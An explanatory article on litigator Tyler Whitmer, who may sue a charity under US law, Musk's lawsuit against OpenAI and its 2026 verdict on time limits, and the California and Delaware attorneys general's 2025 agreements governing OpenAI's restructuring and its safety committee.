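# Tyler Whitmer on Musk v. OpenAI and the use of courts and attorneys general to check AI companies

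## Who Tyler Whitmer is, and who may enforce a charity's promises

Tyler Whitmer is a commercial litigator and the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses US courts and public advocacy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. In 2025 he helped lead a campaign against OpenAI's plan to free its business from the charity that controlled it. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, was already suing the company over its turn away from charity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the chief law officers of those states, were reviewing the plan. The dispute raised an old question in charity law about who may sue a charity that breaks its promises.

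Whitmer spent about sixteen years at large law firms, many of those years as a partner at Quinn Emanuel, and often acted for plaintiffs after financial collapses. He worked on litigation over deceptive lending at Enron, then spent most of a decade on Lehman Brothers creditors' suits against the big banks. He founded LASST in 2024. LASST says on its fundraising page that it helped to organise Not For Private Gain, the coalition that wrote to the two attorneys general about OpenAI. It also helped to write an amicus brief (a written argument from a non-party) that the advocacy group Encode filed in Musk's suit. Whitmer signed the coalition's first letter in April 2025 and co-wrote the follow-up in May. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that the first letter was the work of more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees.

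### Whitmer on evidence under oath

Before he founded LASST, Whitmer had set out a view of what courts do well. He wrote after the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose Future Fund had financed projects in the effective altruism movement. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, kept talking to reporters, and lawyers told Goudsward (2022) that this may have harmed his defence. Many in the movement complained that their own leaders said almost nothing. Whitmer defended that silence in *The relative silence on FTX/SBF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He disclosed that the Future Fund had promised him a grant days before the collapse, and that he no longer expected to receive it.

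Besides the risk to the speaker, Whitmer argued that public statements can mislead lawyers. Honest people misremember, he wrote, and even his cleverest clients had trouble separating what they knew before a dispute from what they later read about it in the press. A witness who says in public that he "knows" something can then appear to have known it all along. Lawyers pursue the false lead, and in a bankruptcy the creditors pay for their time. One reader objected that more information ought to help a court, and put the expected burden of speaking out at roughly $1,000 and two and a half hours. Whitmer replied that testimony can go wrong too, but "at least has the benefit of being relatively structured and under oath".

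He drew on experience and offered no data, and the reader stayed unconvinced. The argument also applies only to witnesses to disputed facts, so it does not count against an open letter that argues from a company's published charter. But it is relevant to what a lawsuit can add to such a letter, since a court can compel people to hand over their emails and answer questions under oath.

### OpenAI as a charity

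OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its 2020 certificate of incorporation, which the podcast 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* quotes, states that its specific purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The certificate irrevocably dedicates the charity's property to that purpose and forbids any private person to profit from it.

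Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, according to the coalition's April 2025 letter, *Not for Private Gain*. In 2019 OpenAI decided it needed more money than donations and loans could bring in, so it set up a for-profit company under the charity. Investors could earn returns up to a cap. Everything above the cap belonged to the charity, and so would AGI itself. The charity also managed the company, which gave it direct control. For example, Whitmer said in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, recorded in May 2025, that if a model looked unsafe just before release, the nonprofit could simply step in and stop it.

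In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the charity from the company. The company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit, and would run the business. The charity would hold shares in the PBC and pay for good works in health care, education and science. Not for Private Gain objected that these causes, though good, were different from the charity's original purpose. It compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the money on other charitable work. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after pressure from both attorneys general, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) recounts. That October, OpenAI completed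 a different restructuring on terms agreed with them.

### Who may sue

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. With an ordinary private trust, it is usually clear who has standing. If a mother leaves money in trust for her two children and the trustee spends it on himself, the children can sue. A charitable trust is property that the law requires its holders to use for a stated charitable purpose, and its beneficiaries are the public or some shifting part of it. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, the leading California case, Justice Traynor (1964) explained that such beneficiaries are too indefinite to enforce the trust, and that usually nobody else is willing to take on the burden of a lawsuit. Under the early common law, the attorney general therefore enforced charitable trusts as the public's representative.

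Delaware and California, the two states that matter to OpenAI, both follow this rule. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in a passage that Not for Private Gain quotes, that state law "unambiguously" places the burden of protecting a charity's beneficiaries on the attorney general. A California statute gives its attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts. OpenAI is an especially clear example of where the rule applies, because its beneficiaries are all of humanity.

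The attorney general's primary responsibility is not exclusive, however, as *Holt* shows. In 1961 most of the trustees of an osteopathic college in Los Angeles began turning it into a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued the rest. California's attorney general had reviewed the change, found nothing in it "detrimental to the public interest", and argued that only he could sue. The court let the three go ahead. Traynor called the attorney general's test "clearly incorrect" because the college held its assets for osteopathy, and a use that merely served the public well did not satisfy the trust. The coalition makes the same kind of argument against the December 2024 plan, and its letter cites *Holt* in support. Justice McComb dissented. He read the statutes as giving only the attorney general the power to sue, and held that a minority of a board should not be able to challenge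 the majority.

California's legislature later put the wider view into a statute. Section 5142, whose text Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5142* reproduces, lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name
- an officer
- a director
- a person with "a reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets
- the attorney general, or a relator, a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue on the state's behalf

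Anyone on the list who sues, other than the attorney general or a relator, must notify the attorney general, who may join the case. The list has no general category for people with a "special interest" in a charity, although Traynor had described the prevailing American view as allowing suits by trustees and anyone else with a sufficient special interest. In other states, including Delaware, a plaintiff has to argue from that general view where no statute settles the point. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Section 5142 is part of the code California wrote for its own nonprofits, so a defendant could argue that the list does not apply to OpenAI.

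### One complaint, five plaintiffs

Suppose a California charity exists to run a children's hospital. Its board votes to sell the hospital to a company and spend the proceeds on college scholarships. Five people file the same complaint, alleging that the board is diverting charitable assets.

If a resident of the city who may one day need the hospital sues on her own, the judge will dismiss her case without considering whether she is right, because she has no more claim to the hospital than any of her neighbours. She can sue only as a relator, with the attorney general's permission. Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) sets out the requirements in *Turner v. Victoria*. The resident applies to the attorney general and serves the application on the charity, which has 15 days to object. If the attorney general agrees, she posts a $500 undertaking and finds guarantors for all the costs of the case.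 She cannot amend her own complaint without permission, and she must send the attorney general every paper filed in the case. The attorney general may take over the suit or drop it at any stage. She may not recover her lawyers' fees even if she wins. The attorney general may also refuse her application at the outset, as California's did when Musk applied.

Whether a donor who gave $5 million can sue depends on the paperwork. If his gift agreement says that the money comes back to him should the hospital close, he has a reversionary interest and can sue under section 5142. A binding contract that restricts the use of his gift should also allow him to sue. If he only wrote a cheque, he is in the same position as the resident, however large the cheque. Philanthropy Roundtable, writing from the donors' side in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, complains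 that courts do not always treat a gift agreement as a binding contract, and the group has promoted a model bill to give donors a right to sue. Musk's case might have clarified how far a donor can enforce a charity's promises, but in 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late.

A current director can sue without permission, even if the board outvoted her and the attorney general supports the sale, as happened in *Holt*.

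In California, a former director's right to sue depends on when she filed. Debra Turner sat on the board of a San Diego foundation and sued her four fellow directors in May 2017 over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. That November the four re-elected one another, and nobody nominated her. Two lower courts threw out her case because she was no longer a director, but the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Guerrero reasoned that the statute specifies who may "bring" an action, and Turner was a director when she brought hers. Any other reading would let accused directors end a lawsuit by removing the person who filed it. A hospital director who sues and then loses her seat may therefore continue, but one who sues after leaving is not on California's list and needs to become a relator or find some other ground. The *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit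 Organizations*, an influential summary of American law, would also allow a suit by a former director who lost her seat for trying to put the harm right.

The attorney general can sue without showing a personal stake, but must then argue that the board is using the charity's assets for something other than their purpose. The board cannot defend itself by saying that scholarships are a good use of money, because the charity holds its assets for a hospital.

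Someone who is allowed to sue might still not get the hospital back. Under section 5142, a judge can cancel the sale only if every party to the contract is in the case and cancelling it is fair. Even then, the sale stands if the buyer paid in good faith without notice of the charitable restriction.

### Why the rule is narrow, and what it costs

Judges say they don't let most people sue to enforce a charity's promises mainly because charities would be harassed. If any citizen could sue, a charity would spend its money on lawyers instead of its charitable work. Suits could also conflict. One person claiming to speak for humanity might ask a court to make OpenAI build AGI faster, while another might ask it to make OpenAI stop, and a ruling against one might not bind the other. Having a single public plaintiff represent everyone avoids this problem.

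The harassment argument is a weak reason to bar directors from suing. Guerrero observed that directors are few, that they have a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act for those they serve rather than themselves), and that any money they recover goes to the charity. The argument is a much stronger reason to bar the general public, but nobody in *Holt* or *Turner* proposed letting the general public sue.

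Under this rule, enforcement depends on elected officials who have many other duties. California had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets when the court decided *Turner*, and the attorney general himself told the judges that he could not "work alone". Traynor had already noted that an attorney general may never hear of the wrongdoing. Even the lower court that ruled against Turner conceded that political concerns may discourage the investigation of respectable trustees. An attorney general was unlikely to miss OpenAI's restructuring, since the company was famous and announced the plan on its own website. But cost and politics were still dangers, because a state office would be taking on one of the richest private companies in the country.

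### Whitmer on the attorneys general

Whitmer starts from the same rule. He told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that Delaware's attorney general is "the regulator that polices charities' adherence to their missions", with far more power over a charity than over an ordinary company. OpenAI's original structure extended that power to the business, because the attorney general supervised the charity and the charity managed the company. Under the December 2024 plan, the charity would have stopped managing the company, and the attorney general would have had that power only over a foundation that gives out grants.

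This is why OpenAI's assurance in May 2025 that the nonprofit would "retain control" did not satisfy Whitmer. Control might mean only the right to choose the PBC's directors, who would have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns and would owe humanity no special duty that an attorney general could enforce. In the May interview with 80,000 Hours, he began to say that the nonprofit must keep at least as much control as before, then corrected himself and said it mattered that the mission come first and that its priority be "enforceable by someone with the ability to really enforce it".

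That requires both a legal right to sue and the means and will to use it. Attorneys general plainly have the right, but their means and will vary with the office and the opponent, and Whitmer's remarks in May dealt mainly with preserving their legal powers. In the April letter, he and others went further and asked that directors and "parties with a special interest", as well as the attorneys general, be able to enforce the duty. This follows the logic of *Holt*, where three outvoted trustees were able to sue even though the attorney general had looked at the case and applied the wrong test. The letter did not define a special interest, and under the general rule, being one of the humans OpenAI exists to benefit would not be enough.

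## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court in California, after dropping an earlier suit in state court. He alleged that they had taken money he gave to a charity and used it to build a business. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, tested whether a donor can enforce a charity's promises when the attorney general has not sued. The case went to a jury in 2026, but Musk lost because he had filed too late.

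### The gifts and the founders' emails

According to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Musk contributed $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and another $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space until September 2020. Much of his case rested on what the other founders told him during those years.

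In September 2017 the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. Musk told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would pay nothing more until they committed themselves. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. But in private notes that November, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

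Unlike an open letter, a lawsuit can force each side to hand over documents. Musk's lawyers got these notes through that process, which is called discovery.

Other documents hurt Musk's case. Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. When the news came out, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him two important details: that the cap on investors' profits was above $250 billion, and that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its assets out of the nonprofit.

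### The request for an injunction

In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the restructuring until trial. By then the complaint had grown to 26 claims, many of them about competition law, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, and xAI, Musk's AI company, had joined as plaintiffs. To win the injunction, they had to show that they would probably succeed at trial, that they would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favoured them, and that the order would serve the public interest.

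Outsiders had the most to say about the public interest. In a press release about its amicus brief, the youth-led advocacy group Encode (2024) argued that the nonprofit's control over the business was a safety mechanism that the planned PBC would lack. It said the restructuring would take away the nonprofit's power to act in an emergency and weaken the company's promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it if that were the safest course. Encode also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control of a technology that might transform society. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell publicly supported the brief.

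LASST helped write the brief and, on a page that asks for donations, credits it with recasting the restructuring as a question of AI safety and setting off the public campaign that followed.

Delaware's attorney general also told the judge, in an amicus brief, that her office was reviewing the restructuring. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Ferguson wrote with another member of the Federal Trade Commission, discusses a federal statement of interest that supported Musk. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees offered a brief through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, arguing that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots, but the judge did not accept it.

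Gonzalez Rogers had already refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. Much of her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) deals with competition law, where the plaintiffs' evidence was thin. For instance, they alleged that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its rivals, but offered three newspaper articles and no statement from an investor who had been told this.

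The charity claim was much closer. The judge called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also wrote that if they had, the balance of hardship "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", as Fortune (2025) reported, so her refusal to block the restructuring was not an endorsement of it. She offered an early trial on the central claims, and Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said he would accept.

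### Whether a donor could sue

Musk needed standing before his case could go to trial. He was no longer a director, so the judge reasoned that under section 5142 his standing had to come from an interest in OpenAI's assets. She held that he had such an interest as a settlor, the person who creates a trust by putting property into it.

OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and in January 2026 she explained her ruling at greater length. She relied partly on *Holt*, where Traynor had remarked in passing that donors who give for particular charitable purposes have an interest in how the charity uses their gifts. She also cited a 2005 California case, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, in which a donor had paid for a university chair in heart and chest surgery and sued when the university failed to appoint someone qualified. The appeal court let the donor proceed, although the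 attorney general could have sued too. She also cited the third edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law, which lists the settlor among those who may enforce a charitable trust.

This reading is more favorable to donors than the wording of section 5142, and the precedents do not all fit Musk's case. The donor in *L.B. Research* had set express conditions, and the money would go to other medical schools if the university broke them, while Musk was relying mainly on emails and conversations. A federal trial judge's view of California law also does not bind other courts, but a donor who wants to sue a charity can now cite the judge's reasoning.

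OpenAI's second objection to Musk's standing was that he had given up any interest in the money by donating it through intermediaries. Much of it went through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that legally own whatever donors put into them, and some went through another nonprofit, YC.org. The judge rejected this objection as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

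Besides standing, Musk had to show that a trust existed. California law requires an intention to create a trust, property for the trust to hold, and a charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk had never specified a purpose for his gifts. Musk answered that he had given them on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge thought the evidence was unclear, and at that stage she had to read it in the light most favourable to Musk, so she sent the question to trial without deciding who was right. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also survived, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

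Musk had tried to sue for the charity as well as for himself. Three of his original claims were derivative, meaning he brought them on the nonprofit's behalf and it would have received any money recovered. The judge dismissed them for lack of standing. *Turner v. Victoria* could not have helped him, since Turner was still a director when she filed, while Musk had left the board six years before he sued.

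The remaining option was to sue on the state's behalf. Musk had tried to bring in California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a plaintiff, and named him as a defendant because he did not respond. Musk and Zilis also applied to become relators. Bonta's office refused in a decision served on 14 April 2025, and OpenAI sent the decision to the judge the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk could then continue only as a donor with his own claim.

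### Who would get the money

That limit caused trouble when Musk had to say what he wanted. In January 2026 he asked for one main remedy, a payment of more than $100 billion from the OpenAI nonprofit to himself. His damages expert, Paul Wazzan, reached the sum by multiplying three quantities:

award = value of the for-profit × the nonprofit's share of it × the fraction of the nonprofit's value due to Musk's gifts

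As a hypothetical example, if the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit owned 40% of it, and half of the nonprofit's value came from Musk, he would receive $100 billion. Estimates of the actual claim range from about $134 billion (AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*) to more than $180 billion (Capital Brief). Under Wazzan's method, the money would have come out of the charity that Musk said he was protecting.

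On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request, now asking for the defendants' gains to go back to the charity. He also asked the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, to remove Altman and Brockman as officers, to undo the October 2025 restructuring, and to supervise OpenAI's future products and deals.

OpenAI (2026) objected within days. It argued that money for the nonprofit was a derivative remedy, and that the judge had already held that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. It also argued that a California statute allows only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general to seek the removal of directors. Court supervision, it said, would displace the two attorneys general, who had approved the restructuring after reviewing it for more than a year. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk's own expert on nonprofits had testified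 that he was concerned about earlier changes, not the 2025 transaction.

OpenAI's procedural objections were strong. Both sides had finished gathering evidence, and the nonprofit was the only OpenAI defendant whose gains Wazzan had analysed. OpenAI's argument about standing is harder to accept in full. If the law lets a settlor enforce a charitable trust, the natural remedy is to return the property to the trust, not to pay the settlor. But OpenAI's position left Musk to choose between a remedy that would drain the charity and one he had no right to request. The case ended before the judge had to decide the question.

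### OpenAI's case against Musk

OpenAI publicly called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment by a competitor. Musk had founded xAI in 2023 and bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI also argued that he had given his money without conditions, as The Decoder (2026) reported, and that he had wanted a for-profit OpenAI as long as he could control it.

The charge of rivalry damaged Musk's credibility, but a competitor can still have a valid claim. The other two arguments concerned the claim itself. If Musk had been willing to turn OpenAI into a business in 2017, he could hardly have given his earlier millions on the condition that it never become one. The evidence on this is mixed. During the 2017 talks he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", yet he also insisted that OpenAI remain philanthropic. His testimony sounds more like a dispute over ownership than a defence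 of charity. According to the Daily Journal, he told the jury that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not grant him a fair share of the equity.

### The verdict and the time limit

Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial opened on 27 April 2026. His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (that the defendants had profited unfairly at his expense) remained, as did the aiding claim against Microsoft. Nine jurors heard roughly three weeks of evidence. The jury was advisory, so the judge was free to disregard its verdict.

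On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

A limitation period is the time the law allows for bringing a claim. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off date for each claim. The American Bazaar lists these dates as 5 August 2021 for the trust claim, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk first filed on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft on 14 November that year, which implies a limit of two years for unjust enrichment and three for the other two claims. According to Capital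 Brief, the jury found that Musk had known of the conduct he complained about as far back as 2021. His 2020 remark about Microsoft made it hard to argue that he hadn't.

Such time limits make it hard for a donor to decide when to sue a charity that changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, took billions of dollars from Microsoft over the next few years, and proposed to separate the charity from the business only in December 2024. A donor who sued in 2019 would have faced a company that still promised to put its mission first, but waiting until the direction was clear risked losing the right to sue.

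California's attorney general has longer to sue than Musk did, because Section 12596 of the state's Government Code allows the attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust. A claim about the company formed in March 2019 could therefore remain open until 2029. The verdict against Musk does not shorten that period, although California had made its own agreement with OpenAI before the verdict.

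The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke one. His trial lawyer, Steven Molo, called the result a "technical" defence and said the evidence of a breach was strong. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle there, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. An appeal is also risky for other donors, because OpenAI could defend its victory by arguing that Musk never had standing, and an appeals court's ruling on that point would carry more weight than the trial judge's.

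### Whitmer on Musk and the suit

Whitmer spoke about the case in his November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a week after the restructuring closed. When the host asked what could still stop the deal, Whitmer first named the attorneys general, who could act if OpenAI broke its commitments to them. He then named Musk, whom he called "a terrible champion of the people these days". He noted that Musk's lawyer had promised to keep fighting the deal in court, so at least one person was still trying to "scuttle" it. Whitmer said he had his own thoughts about the case but that litigation was probably outside the scope of the interview, and he did not say whether Musk ought to win.

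This is consistent with LASST's help on the Encode brief ten months earlier. An amicus can side with a plaintiff on a particular question while disliking both the plaintiff and the rest of the complaint. Encode wanted the judge to stop the restructuring to protect public safety, and it could want that without caring whether xAI had trouble raising money or Musk got his donations back.

An amicus, however, has no control over the case. Encode had argued that no sum could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, and a year later Musk was asking the nonprofit for more than $100 billion. Stuart Russell, who had backed Encode's brief, was to testify for Musk at the trial. When Molo asked what Russell could discuss, Gonzalez Rogers replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The jury therefore never had to weigh the safety argument that had brought Encode and LASST into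 the case.

OpenAI also used the litigation to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised it. A subpoena can compel people outside a case to produce documents or testify. A small organisation that receives one has to pay a lawyer whether it complies or resists, and complying also means searching its files. Musk could afford years of litigation, but the expense may deter an advocacy group with a few employees from getting involved in a lawsuit, even if it supports the central argument.

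## The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware already had the right to sue OpenAI, while Musk had to persuade a judge that he did. Whitmer's work on OpenAI was mostly trying to persuade them to use it. His coalition, Not For Private Gain, wrote to both attorneys general in April and May 2025. In October, the attorneys general let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead after the company made 20 commitments, many of them about safety and the nonprofit's control.

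### What Whitmer asked for in May 2025

By May OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would keep control, but it still planned to turn the business into a PBC. Whitmer feared that the attorneys general would lose power over the business, because a PBC's directors would owe the public no duty that those officials could enforce. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours that month, added that the right to choose the directors would not help the nonprofit much, since investors could sue any director who cared only about the mission. Any replacements the nonprofit chose would have the same legal duty to consider profits.

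Whitmer wanted OpenAI to write the old safeguards into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the public document that creates a company and binds its directors. Those safeguards were in an operating agreement that OpenAI had never published. He thought OpenAI should also publish the agreement, so that outsiders could check whether the new rules were as strong.

### What OpenAI promised

California's agreement, published by the California Department of Justice (2025), is a memorandum of understanding between Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection on nearly the same conditions a day later, on 28 October.

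The most important condition gave Whitmer part of what he had asked for. The PBC's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, such as lobbying, they may still weigh profit against the mission. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. Whitmer thought the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could at least arguably decide this for itself.

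The SSC can order the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not sit on its board. The PBC must also sign a contract that gives the SSC the right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's other powers, and Whitmer's coalition has asked OpenAI to publish it.

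Several other terms help the attorneys general to monitor OpenAI. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. At least once a year, the PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission. An ordinary Delaware PBC reports only to its shareholders, every other year.

The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of these changes:

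- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a material reduction in the rights of the nonprofit's special shares, which let it appoint the PBC's directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

When Bonta receives notice of a change, he may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study it, but he cannot veto it. If OpenAI insists on the change, he has about three weeks to ask a court to stop it.

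### Who can enforce the promises

Bonta can sue over a breach of any of these terms in the Superior Court in San Francisco, which the memorandum names as the court for disputes. The memorandum sets no penalty, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. Only Bonta and the nonprofit are parties, so LASST can report a breach to Bonta but has no right under the memorandum to sue over one. Many of the promises concern the PBC's conduct, but because the PBC is not a party, Bonta would naturally sue the nonprofit that controls it.

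Whitmer told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that Jennings could also sue if OpenAI broke her conditions. She would normally sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for corporate disputes. Bonta probably has the simpler contract claim, because OpenAI signed his document, while hers is a statement of her own position.

Others could also try to enforce two of the terms. If the PBC released a model that the SSC had halted, the nonprofit could sue under its own contract with the PBC. Because the PBC's certificate gives the mission priority, shareholders with a large enough stake could try to enforce that priority in the Court of Chancery.

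Jennings also has an older power, independent of the agreements, to sue the nonprofit's directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Suppose the SSC learns that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but approves it because a delay would cost billions of dollars. Jennings could argue that the directors had betrayed the public, even if OpenAI had held every meeting and published every report on time. If the directors acted with perfect loyalty but the annual report came out three months late, OpenAI would break the agreement without anyone breaching a fiduciary duty.

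The late report would be much easier to prove than a breach of fiduciary duty. A judge can see whether a report exists, but in a fiduciary case Jennings would have to show why the directors acted as they did, and courts usually defer to directors who were honest and careful. California's memorandum restates the directors' duty as one of OpenAI's promises, so Bonta could bring a similar complaint in San Francisco. The promise is useful to him because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. When OpenAI (2025) wrote to him in May about another group's petition, the scope of his authority was one of the points in dispute. The memorandum now states that he supervises out-of-state charities such as OpenAI.

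### Three baselines

Whitmer's verdict on the deal depends on what he compares it with. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which he co-wrote, sets the outcome beside the old structure and the December 2024 plan. Its main findings are these:

| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
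| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None | Approves safety decisions and appoints PBC directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19%, according to press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |

The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

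Whitmer had no doubt that the outcome was better than the December plan, but he found it harder to compare with the old structure. The nonprofit had lost direct management of the business, and a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can now remove directors whom the nonprofit appoints. He thought this removal power mattered little in practice. If the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it, and shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in a year. The attorneys general were also now watching OpenAI and had specific promises to enforce, so he accepted that one could reasonably argue the public was better off than before.

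Whitmer called the result "a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI was meant to be when it began in 2015. OpenAI had once allowed profits only to fund its mission, and he thought the restructuring had partly made profit a goal in itself. Speaking for himself and not the coalition, he said holding OpenAI to its original form would have been better for the world, though he acknowledged that the original vision may have been naive.

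Whitmer most regretted that the nonprofit had lost exclusive control over AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. The PBC may now sell AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032. In its statement, the coalition called this "a poignant loss" but conceded that nonprofit control of AGI would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing. Wiblin suggested that investors might not have paid for a company that would have to give up its most valuable product. Whitmer replied that OpenAI had not seemed to have much trouble raising money, but that he lacked the information to settle the question. How much the public has lost also depends on how quickly AGI transforms the economy. A fast change would give whoever controls AGI enormous power, while a gradual one could benefit people through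 ordinary products. Whitmer thought a fast change was likely enough that the loss "stings".

### Whether the old control was real

One listener wrote to the programme that the public had lost little, because nonprofit control had not been real for years and OpenAI already behaved like any other technology company. On this view, narrower powers that the directors take seriously are worth more than broad powers they ignore. Whitmer called this "a pretty reasonable take", though he wished its description of OpenAI were untrue.

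The consumer group Public Citizen drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023. After the deal, the group's co-president Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was still "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. If the old board did not use complete control, there is little reason to expect nearly the same people to use partial control. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the PBC's. Whitmer would have preferred boards that shared only about two directors.

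Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026 is evidence against Weissman's strongest claim. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said that the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. He did not make clear how serious the risks were, so his testimony shows that the committee can slow a release but not that it would stop one at great cost.

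### Why the attorneys general stopped there

Whitmer did not blame Bonta and Jennings for the gaps. They were elected officials negotiating with what he called the most valuable private company in history, and Microsoft was pressing its own interests. He also mentioned press reports that California officials had felt an implied threat that OpenAI would leave the state.

California's documents support that last point. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and its first numbered promise is to keep both headquarters there. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's staying in California among the concessions Bonta won. Keeping OpenAI in the state helps Bonta supervise it, but it does nothing for most of the charity's beneficiaries, who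 live elsewhere.

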